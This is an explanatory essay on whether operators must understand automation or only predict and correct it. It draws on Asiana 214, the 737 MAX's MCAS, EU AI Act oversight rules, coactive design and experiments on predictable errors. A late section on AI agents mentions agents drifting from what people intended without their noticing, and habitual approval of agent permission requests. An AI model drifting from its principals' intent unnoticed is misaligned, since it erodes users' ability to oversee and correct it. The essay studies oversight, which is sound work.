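At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. Asiana's procedures called for the crew to abandon the landing at that point. At about 200 feet the crew noticed that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

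Raising the nose was reasonable if the autothrottle was controlling the speed. According to Informa Markets, it would have worked on the Airbus the pilot was used to, and on the 777 if the autothrottle had not been in HOLD.

The accident shows a problem with judging the autothrottle by its record. The pilots' association AOPA reported that the NTSB found the aircraft and its systems had behaved as designed, so a log of autothrottle malfunctions would not include this flight. The pilot needed to know what the autothrottle would do after someone pulled the levers back, and could not have learned that from a count of past failures.

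The NTSB blamed a "faulty mental model" of the automation's logic for the pilot's accidental deactivation of speed control. The pilot did not know what the autothrottle would do or which of its rules applied, which are two of the three senses of understanding. Knowing how its software worked inside would have added nothing, because the pilot needed only one rule, that an autothrottle in HOLD will not add power.

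Knowing that rule might well have saved the aircraft, but there are reasons to doubt it would have been enough. The instructor, an experienced 777 captain, also missed the change to HOLD. A pilot can know exactly what a mode does and still not notice that the aircraft is in it. The instruments also showed the falling speed, and the NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It thought more practice flying the 777 by hand would most likely have led the pilot to recognise the loss of speed and add power, which does not require a better understanding of the autothrottle.

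The design was also part of the problem. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, among the contributing factors. If both flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the aircraft at 137 knots, but the crew turned them off and on in a sequence that always left at least one on. A pilot would have to learn many rules to guard against details like this. The NTSB called for better training, a simpler design, and a low-speed warning suited to landing, because the existing warning was designed for cruising.

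Asiana made a stronger version of this complaint. The airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. WGBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) also quotes him as saying that designers trying to compensate for human error had unwittingly created opportunities for worse errors.

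### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Asiana pilot had misunderstood a system that the manual described poorly, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had been given no description of a function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time, and it could act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

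On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain repeatedly used the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, to bring the nose back up. The first officer then took over the controls and corrected less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS as a contributing factor in their 2019 final report.

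The pilots did not know that the nose would go down again a few seconds after each correction, or what was pushing it down. A short description of MCAS, with instructions for stopping it, would probably have improved their chances considerably.

However, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, also without knowing about MCAS. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they noticed that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, turned off its electric motor with two cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. They recognised a pattern of behaviour and had a way to stop it, which is close to what the third position requires. One success does not show that most crews would do the same. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree. In a separate 2019 report, US investigators found that Boeing had not tested how pilots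 would respond to MCAS with all those alerts at once.

The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. By then Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing had told airlines that MCAS existed. The pilots used the cut-out switches, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to bring the stabiliser back with the hand-operated wheel. They turned the electric motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover. Besides knowing what to switch off, the pilots needed to reduce speed early enough for the wheel to work.

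Regulators began letting the MAX fly again in late 2020, after requiring a redesign of MCAS and pilot training on it. The new version compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and lets the pilot overpower it with the control column. Training alone would have left pilots to deal with a dangerous function whenever a single sensor failed.

### Understanding in the EU AI Act

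The European Union has written a form of this view into law. Its AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including certain systems used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables their overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it.

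This requires an overseer to know what the system can and cannot do, but does not require anyone to understand its internals. The overseer must also be able to interpret its output, taking into account the available tools, which experiments have found to be of mixed help. The original proposal, quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), was stricter and required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final text replaced "fully" with "properly" and limited the duty to the relevant capacities and limitations.

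As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft autopilots, because civil aviation has its own rules. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

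It may be hard to tell whether a provider has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check for effective oversight, which depends partly on what the overseer understands. A manual can describe every limitation and still leave its reader with the wrong idea of how the system works. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so one overseer who understands the system well is not enough.

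### How much understanding is enough

One objection is that nobody can fully understand a complex machine. Sheridan rules out such understanding for large neural networks and expects only a small subset of users to be able to understand any other particular piece of advanced software. If reliance required full understanding, hardly anyone could justifiably rely on an airliner, let alone a learned system.

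Defenders of the understanding view can reply that operators need to understand only the machine's modes and limits, not its source code. The Asiana pilot lacked a rule about HOLD, and the Lion Air pilots lacked a few sentences about MCAS. Air traffic control offers some support. Controllers in several European centres use an alert that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that they came to accept and rely on it despite known reliability problems, and concludes that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can see its benefits. This is evidence that understanding a machine's limits can be enough for people to accept it, but it does not show how well they judge individual alerts.

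An operator's understanding of a machine's limits also doesn't cover every failure. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, distinguish a self-driving system's limitations, where it can hand control back to the driver, from malfunctions, which are sudden errors in conditions it should be able to handle. Drivers can learn the limitations in advance, but to recognize a malfunction they have to know how the system normally drives and notice the difference.

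Knowing the reason for a rule can help operators in situations that a list of rules doesn't cover. The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that on older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. HOLD mode removed that step by having the autothrottle give up control when it detected the pilot moving the levers. Someone who knows this can work out that thrust now depends on the pilot, even without remembering every condition for entering the mode. It is therefore worth teaching operators some of the reasons behind a design, even if they will never see the software.

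The reply is harder to apply to learned systems. Engineers wrote the 777's modes and could, in principle, list them all, but the developers of a trained neural network have to find its limits by testing. The operator's list of limits is therefore largely a record of performance under different conditions, and it may omit conditions that nobody thought to test. Knowledge of the task can fill some of these gaps, as knowing how hospitals treat asthma did for the network that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

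## The case that predictable, correctable behaviour is enough

One Lion Air crew survived the MCAS fault without knowing that MCAS existed, and people who hold the third position generalise from cases like this. They say an operator needs to predict and correct a machine only where the person's work and the machine's work depend on each other, and can leave its inner workings to its designers. If they are right, operators could rely on some neural networks before anyone has explained how they work.

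### What teammates need from each other

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together. In a *joint activity*, such as a relay race or driving in traffic, what each person does depends on what the others do. The participants have to agree, usually without saying so, to work together. They have to be able to predict each other's actions, and to change them as conditions change. They also need *common ground*, which is their shared relevant knowledge and assumptions. A driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that their usual predictions no longer apply.

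From these requirements Klein and colleagues drew ten challenges for designers. A machine that works as a team player should:

1. commit to the shared goal, and give notice when it can no longer do its part
2. have an adequate model of what its partners intend and how they are getting on
3. be predictable, and be able to predict its partners
4. accept direction
5. show its status and intentions
6. interpret its partners' signals
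7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. treat plans as provisional and open to its partners' changes
9. help direct attention to what matters
10. help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes

No machine of 2004 could do all this. Klein and colleagues thought future machines might at best resemble a young child or a novice on the team. An operator with one machine can manage with less. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named two basic needs: to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Neither need requires the operator to know how the machine works inside.

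In the ten challenges paper, Klein and colleagues describe how an autopilot can mask wing icing or an uneven fuel load until the autopilot nears its limit and the crew have to take over. Someone who thinks pilots must understand the machine would teach them that autopilots do this. Klein and colleagues would instead have the autopilot signal that it is having trouble. They warn that this is hard to do well, because an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late.

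They also saw a conflict between predictability and intelligence. People readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms they can easily understand, but hesitate with complex ones. A machine that adapts to its operator may also become harder to predict. One remedy is a *policy*, a rule that limits what the machine may do and that people can change without rewriting its software. For example, a policy might keep a delivery robot out of stairwells. Its operator could then be confident that it would stay out of them, even without being able to predict its route.

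### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these ideas into a method for building machines. Under this method, designers provide three properties, each applying to both the person and the machine.

- **Observability** means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability** means that each partner's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning.
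- **Directability** means that each partner can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers need to provide only enough of each of these to support the ways the partners depend on each other, and too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

To find those dependencies, the designer draws up an *interdependence analysis table*, breaking the task into steps and rating how well one partner can do each step alone and how much the other could help. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a robot built by the roboticist Terry Fong, which drives around while a person assists from a distance. The table below is a simplified version with three steps.

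| Step | Robot alone | Operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Can do it | Not needed |
| Judge whether the robot can drive through it | Sometimes wrong | Would make the judgement more reliable |
| Drive through or go round | Can do it | Not needed |

The partners depend on each other only for the judgement in the middle row. The designer then works out what each partner needs for that judgement.

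| | Operator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Must see | A picture of the obstacle | The operator's answer |
| Must foresee | The robot will ask before driving on if it is unsure, and will decide alone if no answer comes in time | The answer may come late or not at all |
| Must be able to change | Whether the robot drives through or goes round | What the operator is attending to, by sending a question |

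Fong met these needs with a handheld computer that showed the picture and a yes-or-no question. Its user could do the job well without knowing how the robot's software recognised obstacles. But the design works only if the robot sends a question whenever its software is likely to be wrong. If the software classifies a ditch as a shadow with high confidence, the operator will get no question. So the operator also needs to know which obstacles the software is likely to misclassify without triggering a question.

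Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. The researchers first scripted grasping and lifting the hose as one fixed sequence. It kept failing because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to. They then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but the only remedy for a bad step was to abort and write a new script. In the version that worked, the operator could also alter, repeat or skip steps.

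During the five hose runs in the contest, the operator paused scripts about nine times per run and made about seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up.

Winning does not prove much about the method, since the teams differed in many other ways. The winners had built the system they were operating, so they presumably knew much about how it worked. The three versions of the script are more useful evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same. Seeing and predicting the next action did not help the operator enough until the operator could also change it. However, Johnson and colleagues give no failure counts for the first two versions.

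The operator may need detailed control of the robot's arm, even if they rarely use it. For 99 percent of arm commands, the operator dragged a virtual arm that turned red if the real one could not reach the position. The other commands moved individual joints, and three of the five runs would have failed without them, so the operator had to know both methods.

Not everyone accepts that designers should start from interdependence. An older approach ranks systems by *level of automation*, or how much of a task the machine does. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that critics, including Bradshaw, objected that such rankings treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix in advance who does what. Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels describe ways of sharing control and help designers work out the effects on workload and awareness. The two approaches seem compatible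 in practice. A designer could assign a level to Fong's robot, but would not learn from the level alone that the operator needs a picture of the obstacle.

### Predictable paths and legible paths

Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" to mean both doing what the operator expects and letting the operator work out what the machine is doing. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that the two can conflict.

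Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups. Its motion is *predictable* if an observer who knows which cup it will take would expect the path it follows, so P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal, is high. The motion is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early, so P(goal | path so far) is high before the hand reaches the cup.

Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient motion, so they consider less efficient paths less probable. In a simple version, the shorter a path is, the more efficient it is. Suppose an observer who knows the goal considers a path half as probable for every extra 3 cm. The cups stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot is going to take the left one. It can move straight to the cup, or it can first head for a point 30 cm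 forward and 20 cm to the left and turn towards the cup from there.

To infer the goal, the observer asks how sensible the motion so far would be for each cup. Both cups are equally far from the start, so if both goals were equally likely to begin with, only the remaining distances matter. With *d*_L and *d*_R as the distances from the hand to the left and right cups,

P(left | path so far) = 2^(−*d*_L/3) / (2^(−*d*_L/3) + 2^(−*d*_R/3))

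| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 60.8 cm | 67.7 cm |
| Probability compared with the straight path, if the observer knows the goal | 1 | About 0.2 |
| Distance to the left cup when the hand is 30 cm forward | 30.4 cm | 31.6 cm |
| Distance to the right cup at that point | 33.5 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Probability that the robot wants the left cup, as judged at that point | 67% | 92% |

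To an observer who knows the goal, the straight path is about five times as probable as the bent one, which looks odd. But an observer who doesn't know the goal would still give the right cup a one-in-three chance halfway along the straight path. The bent path makes the goal much clearer to that observer.

Which path is better depends on what the operator already knows. Someone who has just asked for the left cup doesn't need a hint about where the arm is going, and will wonder why it is swinging wide. Someone who wants to pick up whichever cup the robot leaves needs to know early which one it is reaching for. Pilots can be in either position. A pilot who selected 8,000 feet wants the autopilot to level off there in the usual way. But if the autopilot changes mode by itself, the pilot needs to be able to tell from the cockpit what it is now set to do.

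Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In the simple model, the observer becomes more certain the further left the hand swings, but real people may start to suspect that the robot is reaching for neither cup. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far a path could depart from what people expect. In tests with novices, motion within the limit was significantly more legible. Beyond it, the motion confused people, and they were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

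The observer's position also matters. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything. A person sitting to the side of the robot would see a swing to the left mostly as a change in depth, and might miss it.

### Probing the machine

Operators still have to learn what a machine will do. In the 2013 article *Trust in Automation*, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink proposed *active exploration for trusting*. Operators would deliberately keep probing the machine to find out where it can and cannot be trusted, rather than settle on one fixed level of trust.

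The operator of Fong's robot, for example, could put a cardboard box, a clump of tall grass and a sheet of glass in its way and note which ones make it ask for help. If it drives into the glass without asking, the operator has found a failure that months of ordinary use might not have shown, because ordinary use includes hard cases only when they happen to come up. Wood's handlers do much the same when they try to trick a system before it goes into use.

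Probing has limits as well. Nobody can safely try out a fault close to the ground except in a simulator, which may not behave like the aircraft. A learned system may handle one clump of grass correctly and fail on the next, for no reason the operator can see. The operator also has to think of the right probe. Someone who knows that the robot finds obstacles with a laser is more likely to think of testing it with glass, so a little knowledge of how the machine works makes probing much more productive.

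### Where prediction and correction fall short

Predictability can reduce an operator's need to understand a machine, but the machine must still be competent. A machine that passes every weld it inspects is predictable but useless. Those who think predictable, correctable behaviour is enough can accept this, because an operator who knows that the machine passes everything will not use it. Predictability helps more when a machine does most of a job well. If it finds cracks but always misses air pockets, the inspector can look for air pockets. Researchers have measured how much it helps when errors are predictable in this way.

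Predictability can also make a machine perform worse. In the example with the cups, the legible path is 11 percent longer than the direct one. A policy that keeps a delivery robot out of stairwells does so even when a stairwell would be the best route. The coactive designers answer that only the behaviour the operator depends on has to be predictable. Better teamwork may also make up for the lost performance. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and the results suggested that such motion improved performance as well as trust and comfort.

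A more serious problem is that correction takes time. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and act, and the machine has to respond, all before the harm becomes irreversible. At 500 feet, Asiana 214 was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, or 20 feet a second. At that rate, an aircraft at 200 feet, where the crew noticed they were low and slow, would reach the ground in ten seconds, and jet engines need several seconds to go from idle to full power. The Ethiopian pilots used the right switches, but they were already flying too fast for that to be enough.

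*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that operators of more autonomous systems can lose track of the situation and be less able to intervene when control returns to them.

Designers can move the correction earlier. Fong's robot asks before it drives on, and a policy rules out an action before anyone has to stop it. An autopilot that showed it was having trouble with ice would give the crew extra minutes. But some tasks don't allow time for this. In the DARPA contest, signals took at least half a second to travel over the network, so the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. Johnson and colleagues therefore worked hard to make the walking software reliable. In such cases designers depend on the machine's proven reliability, as Sheridan does for the rods that shut down a reactor, and the third position no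 longer offers a separate answer.

People who want operators to understand their machines also object that nobody can predict a machine's behaviour in a new situation from its past behaviour alone. Both sides would have taught the Asiana pilot the rule about HOLD, but they disagree about whether to teach the reason for it as well. An alert that the machine was no longer controlling the speed would help even a pilot who had forgotten the rule, provided the designers had foreseen the need for it.

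### AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply these ideas to *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing a program or filling in a series of web pages. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires based on the theory of joint activity. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five quite different types, and they advise caution in applying findings from one kind of team to another. An operator who steers a robot's arm may have little in common with a programmer whose agent edits files for an hour.

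An agent that asks for help when it is unsure has the same weakness as Fong's robot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a way to measure it. The measure pairs each task the agent succeeded at with each task it failed, and gives the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means it always was, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This is narrower than predictability in the coactive sense, because it covers only whether the agent will succeed, not what it will do. Even a perfect score may not help much in practice. An agent that reports 99 percent confidence in all its successes and 98 percent in all its failures would score 1, but a user who did not know to set the cutoff between those two figures would trust it every time.

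Other work tests whether agents can take correction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six language models 165 tasks on websites and interrupted them partway through. Each interruption added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request, or withdrew a detail. After an added requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten further actions and 55 percent within thirty. The weakest completed about 23 percent.

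These models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The comparison runs also never received the missing requirement, so the figures do not separate failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the task. Even so, most of the agents that adapted did so within about ten actions, so a user who sees no sign of the change by then has good reason to step in again.

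An agent's user also has to notice when something needs correcting. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that an agent can drift from what people intended without their noticing, and proposes checkpoints for its outputs. In *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026), people who had an agent in their team's chat found it hard to judge how far to trust it without a clear mental model of how it worked. Many found it unpredictable, and some set up private chats without it. This could support either side, since the users may only have needed to know better what the agent would do, or may also have needed to know why.

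Programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can approve each action in advance or let the agent work and interrupt it. In an Anthropic study that The Decoder reported on in 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted more often during complex tasks, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. This looks like the supervision that the third position recommends, but the reports do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

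Approving each step may give users less control than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that they may do so out of habit. Anthropic was arguing for a mode with fewer requests, and a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But a user who has approved the last thirty requests may not read the next one closely, and the agent will still act on that approval.

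## Does it matter whether a machine's errors are predictable?

An operator who can predict where a machine will make errors can correct them or do those cases by hand, rather than having to accept the errors or check everything. The view that predictable, correctable behaviour is enough depends on this advantage, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how large it could be.

### Bias and spread

Suppose two machines weigh sacks of flour. Machine A reads 4 grams too high on average, and its readings vary around that average with a standard deviation, or spread, of 3 grams. Machine B is right on average, but its readings have a spread of 5 grams. A common way to score such machines is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared errors, which has two parts:

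mean squared error = bias² + spread²

| | Bias | Spread | Mean squared error | After the operator corrects for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 4 | 3 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 9 |
| Machine B | 0 | 5 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 25 |

By this score the machines are equally accurate. But an operator who knows about A's bias can subtract 4 grams from every reading, which cuts A's score to 9. No such correction would help B, because its average error is already zero.

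The operator first has to learn A's bias by checking some sacks on an accurate scale. If the operator checks *n* sacks and subtracts their average error from later readings, A's mean squared error falls to 9 + 9/*n*, which is 18 after one sack and 10 after nine. The same correction raises B's mean squared error from 25 to 25 + 25/*n*, so adjusting B after checking one sack doubles that error to 50.

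An operator can reduce random errors by averaging repeated readings. If each machine weighs every sack four times and the random errors are independent, averaging cuts B's error to about 6 but A's only to about 18, because A's bias is the same in all four readings. So A is better for an operator who has learned its bias, and B may be better for one who can repeat readings but has no accurate scale to check them against.

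### Errors the operator can recognise

Many machines give answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a machine judges 1,000 welds and gets 900 right, while an inspector working alone would get 80 percent right on any kind of weld. If the machine misjudges all 100 welds in thin plate and no others, the inspector can judge those instead and get 80 right, bringing the pair's total to 980.

If nothing distinguishes the 100 welds the machine gets wrong from the others, the inspector does best to rely on the machine for every weld, which gets 900 right. Taking over 100 welds at random would lower the total to 890 on average, because the inspector would get 80 of them right and the machine would get 90.

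In practice, a machine is rarely wrong about every item in a class. Suppose all 100 errors are in thin plate, but the machine also gets some thin-plate welds right. The inspector gives up those correct answers by taking over the whole class. If there are *N* thin-plate welds, the pair gets (1,000 − *N*) + 0.8*N* = 1,000 − 0.2*N* welds right.

| Thin-plate welds | Machine's accuracy on them | Right in total if the inspector takes them over |
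|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 980 |
| 200 | 50% | 960 |
| 400 | 75% | 920 |
| 500 | 80% | 900 |

In the last row the gain disappears because the machine is as accurate as the inspector on thin-plate welds, even though the inspector still knows that every error is there. Predictable errors therefore help only if the operator can do better than the machine where it is weak, and they help most when the operator can identify a small group of cases that contains most of the errors.

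Other people can also learn the pattern of a machine's errors. If a luggage scanner always misses ceramic knives, its operator can search for them by hand, but a smuggler who finds out can choose to carry them.

### Constant and variable faults

Lee and See conclude from early experiments by Muir and Moray in 1996 and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in 2000 that the predictability of a machine's faults affects trust as much as their size does. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error did.

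This is consistent with the arithmetic of the flour sacks, though it may look irrational. A machine that always reads exactly 10 grams too high has a mean squared error of 100, which falls to zero once the operator subtracts 10 grams from each reading. A machine with no bias and a spread of 3 grams has a mean squared error of 9, but the operator can't correct it. An operator who can't compensate for the bias should still prefer the second machine.

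Victor Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Lee and See also review experiments by Lee and Moray and by Itoh and colleagues in which faults persisted. Trust declined until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Knowing only that a machine sometimes errs can also help. Wickens and colleagues studied pilots using a display that predicted where aircraft would go. Pilots who knew the display was not completely reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data.

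But a known, harmless fault may still reduce trust in a machine. The experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Distrust in one function also spread to another function of the same component, though not to separate components. This could cancel the benefit of a recognisable error. The inspector gets 980 welds right only by continuing to rely on the machine for the other 900. An inspector who loses trust because of the thin-plate errors and checks every weld by hand will get 800 right.

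These findings mostly concern trust and reliance. They don't measure how much better people do their work when a machine's errors are predictable.

### A missile-defence game

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021), Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues measured performance as well as trust. Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fell towards cities. A software agent aimed at the missiles, but only the player could fire. The player could also take over the aiming at any time.

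The researchers varied the agents' reliability and predictability separately. Every imperfect agent's aim had some random scatter. The predictable agents also aimed off target in a constant direction, such as above and to the right, which the researchers chose at random for each player. They tuned the agents in simulations without players so that the two reliable ones hit about 70 percent of the missiles and the two unreliable ones about 30 percent.

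Each person played first without help and then with every agent, including a perfect one, in random order. Each session had three 90-second rounds. Missiles arrived every four seconds in the first round, every two in the next and every one in the last, and they fell faster each round. After each round, players rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 11.

| Agent | Trust | Share of missiles hit | Seconds per round the player steered | Workload score |
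|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.61 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Reliable, predictable errors | 7.82 | 0.82 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Reliable, unpredictable errors | 6.28 | 0.72 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Unreliable, predictable errors | 2.16 | 0.60 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable errors | 2.17 | 0.58 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| None | – | 0.64 | 25.1 | – |

With the reliable agents, predictable errors raised trust from 6.28 to 7.82 and the share of missiles hit from 0.72 to 0.82. Both differences were statistically significant and large by the usual standards. Players working with the unpredictable agent hit about as many missiles as it did alone in the simulations, so their corrections seem to have added little. With the predictable agent they hit many more, even though they steered for only half as long, possibly because nudging the crosshair the same way each time is quicker than working out a new correction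 for every shot.

With the unreliable agents, predictability made no difference to trust and hardly any to the share of missiles hit. Players found the predictable agent slightly less demanding, but they did no better with either agent than alone. Daronnat and colleagues say these agents were too unreliable for people to notice how their errors differed. The predictable agent also had a wide scatter on top of its constant error, so a player who noticed the error would have gained less by correcting it. The experiment therefore doesn't show where between 30 and 70 percent reliability the benefit begins.

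The result for the reliable agents is probably the best direct evidence that predictable errors help, but the game made the errors unusually easy to learn. Players saw at once how far each shot had missed and in which direction. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The players also spent only four and a half minutes with each agent. The two reliable agents did not differ significantly when they played alone, but that doesn't prove they were equally good.

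### Error boundaries in AI systems

Unlike the predictable agents' errors, an AI system's errors seldom all go in the same direction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) described a system's errors by their *error boundary*, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. In experiments, they varied how simple the boundary was to describe (*parsimony*), how far chance decided whether the system erred in a given kind of case (*stochasticity*), and how many features described each case. People formed more accurate mental models of the system, and did better with it, when the boundary was simple and consistent and the cases had few features.

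In the weld example, "wrong on thin plate" is a simple and consistent boundary. "Wrong on thin plate if the weld is longer than 20 centimetres and the operator started it from the left" is just as consistent but much harder to discover. A machine that gets thin plate wrong half the time has a simple but stochastic boundary. The inspector can learn it, but taking over thin plate will then gain 60 correct welds instead of 80.

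A consistent error can look random to someone who has not found the rule behind it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in AI systems that fought alongside people in a computer game. One system stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who had noticed only the first condition would have seen the system fail sometimes but not always when that condition was met.

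Players who understood a fault could switch the AI off at the right time, or use their own units to draw the enemy out of the bottom left so that the fault never occurred. Players with better mental models of the AI did better with it, although they may have been better players to begin with. The researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one.

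Operators can sometimes be told how a machine errs instead of having to find the pattern themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performed in tests on particular groups of cases. In a 2008 experiment on assessing military threats, cited by Daronnat and colleagues, Fan and colleagues found that people calibrated their trust better and performed better when told about an agent's errors, but that too much of this information quickly overloaded them.

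An update can destroy the benefit of a known error pattern even when it makes the system more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats a user's mental model as a rule for when to trust the system, and examines how developers can update the system without disrupting that rule. Suppose an update raises the weld machine's score from 900 to 930, but spreads the 70 remaining errors evenly over all the welds. If the inspector continues to do the 100 thin-plate welds by hand, the inspector will get 80 of them right and the machine will get 837 of the others right, so the total falls from 980 to 917. Even an inspector who learns of the change and relies on the machine for every weld will reach only 930, which is 50 more errors than the pair made before the update.

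### What people expect of language models

Language models have no fixed list of tasks, so users have to guess from a few answers what else a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how seeing the answer to one question changed people's expectations about another.

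People's guesses about what the models could do followed regular patterns, but the models' actual abilities often did not fit those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers made people confident about questions it would get wrong. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how often models fail now. But this kind of misjudgment doesn't depend on a particular failure rate. A person who can solve a hard mathematics problem can almost certainly count the cups in a photograph, and it is natural to expect the same of a machine.

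*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models meet that expectation. Its 544 questions, which come in groups of four close variants, are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent. The best of them reached 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve at least one question in every group, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities without always applying them.

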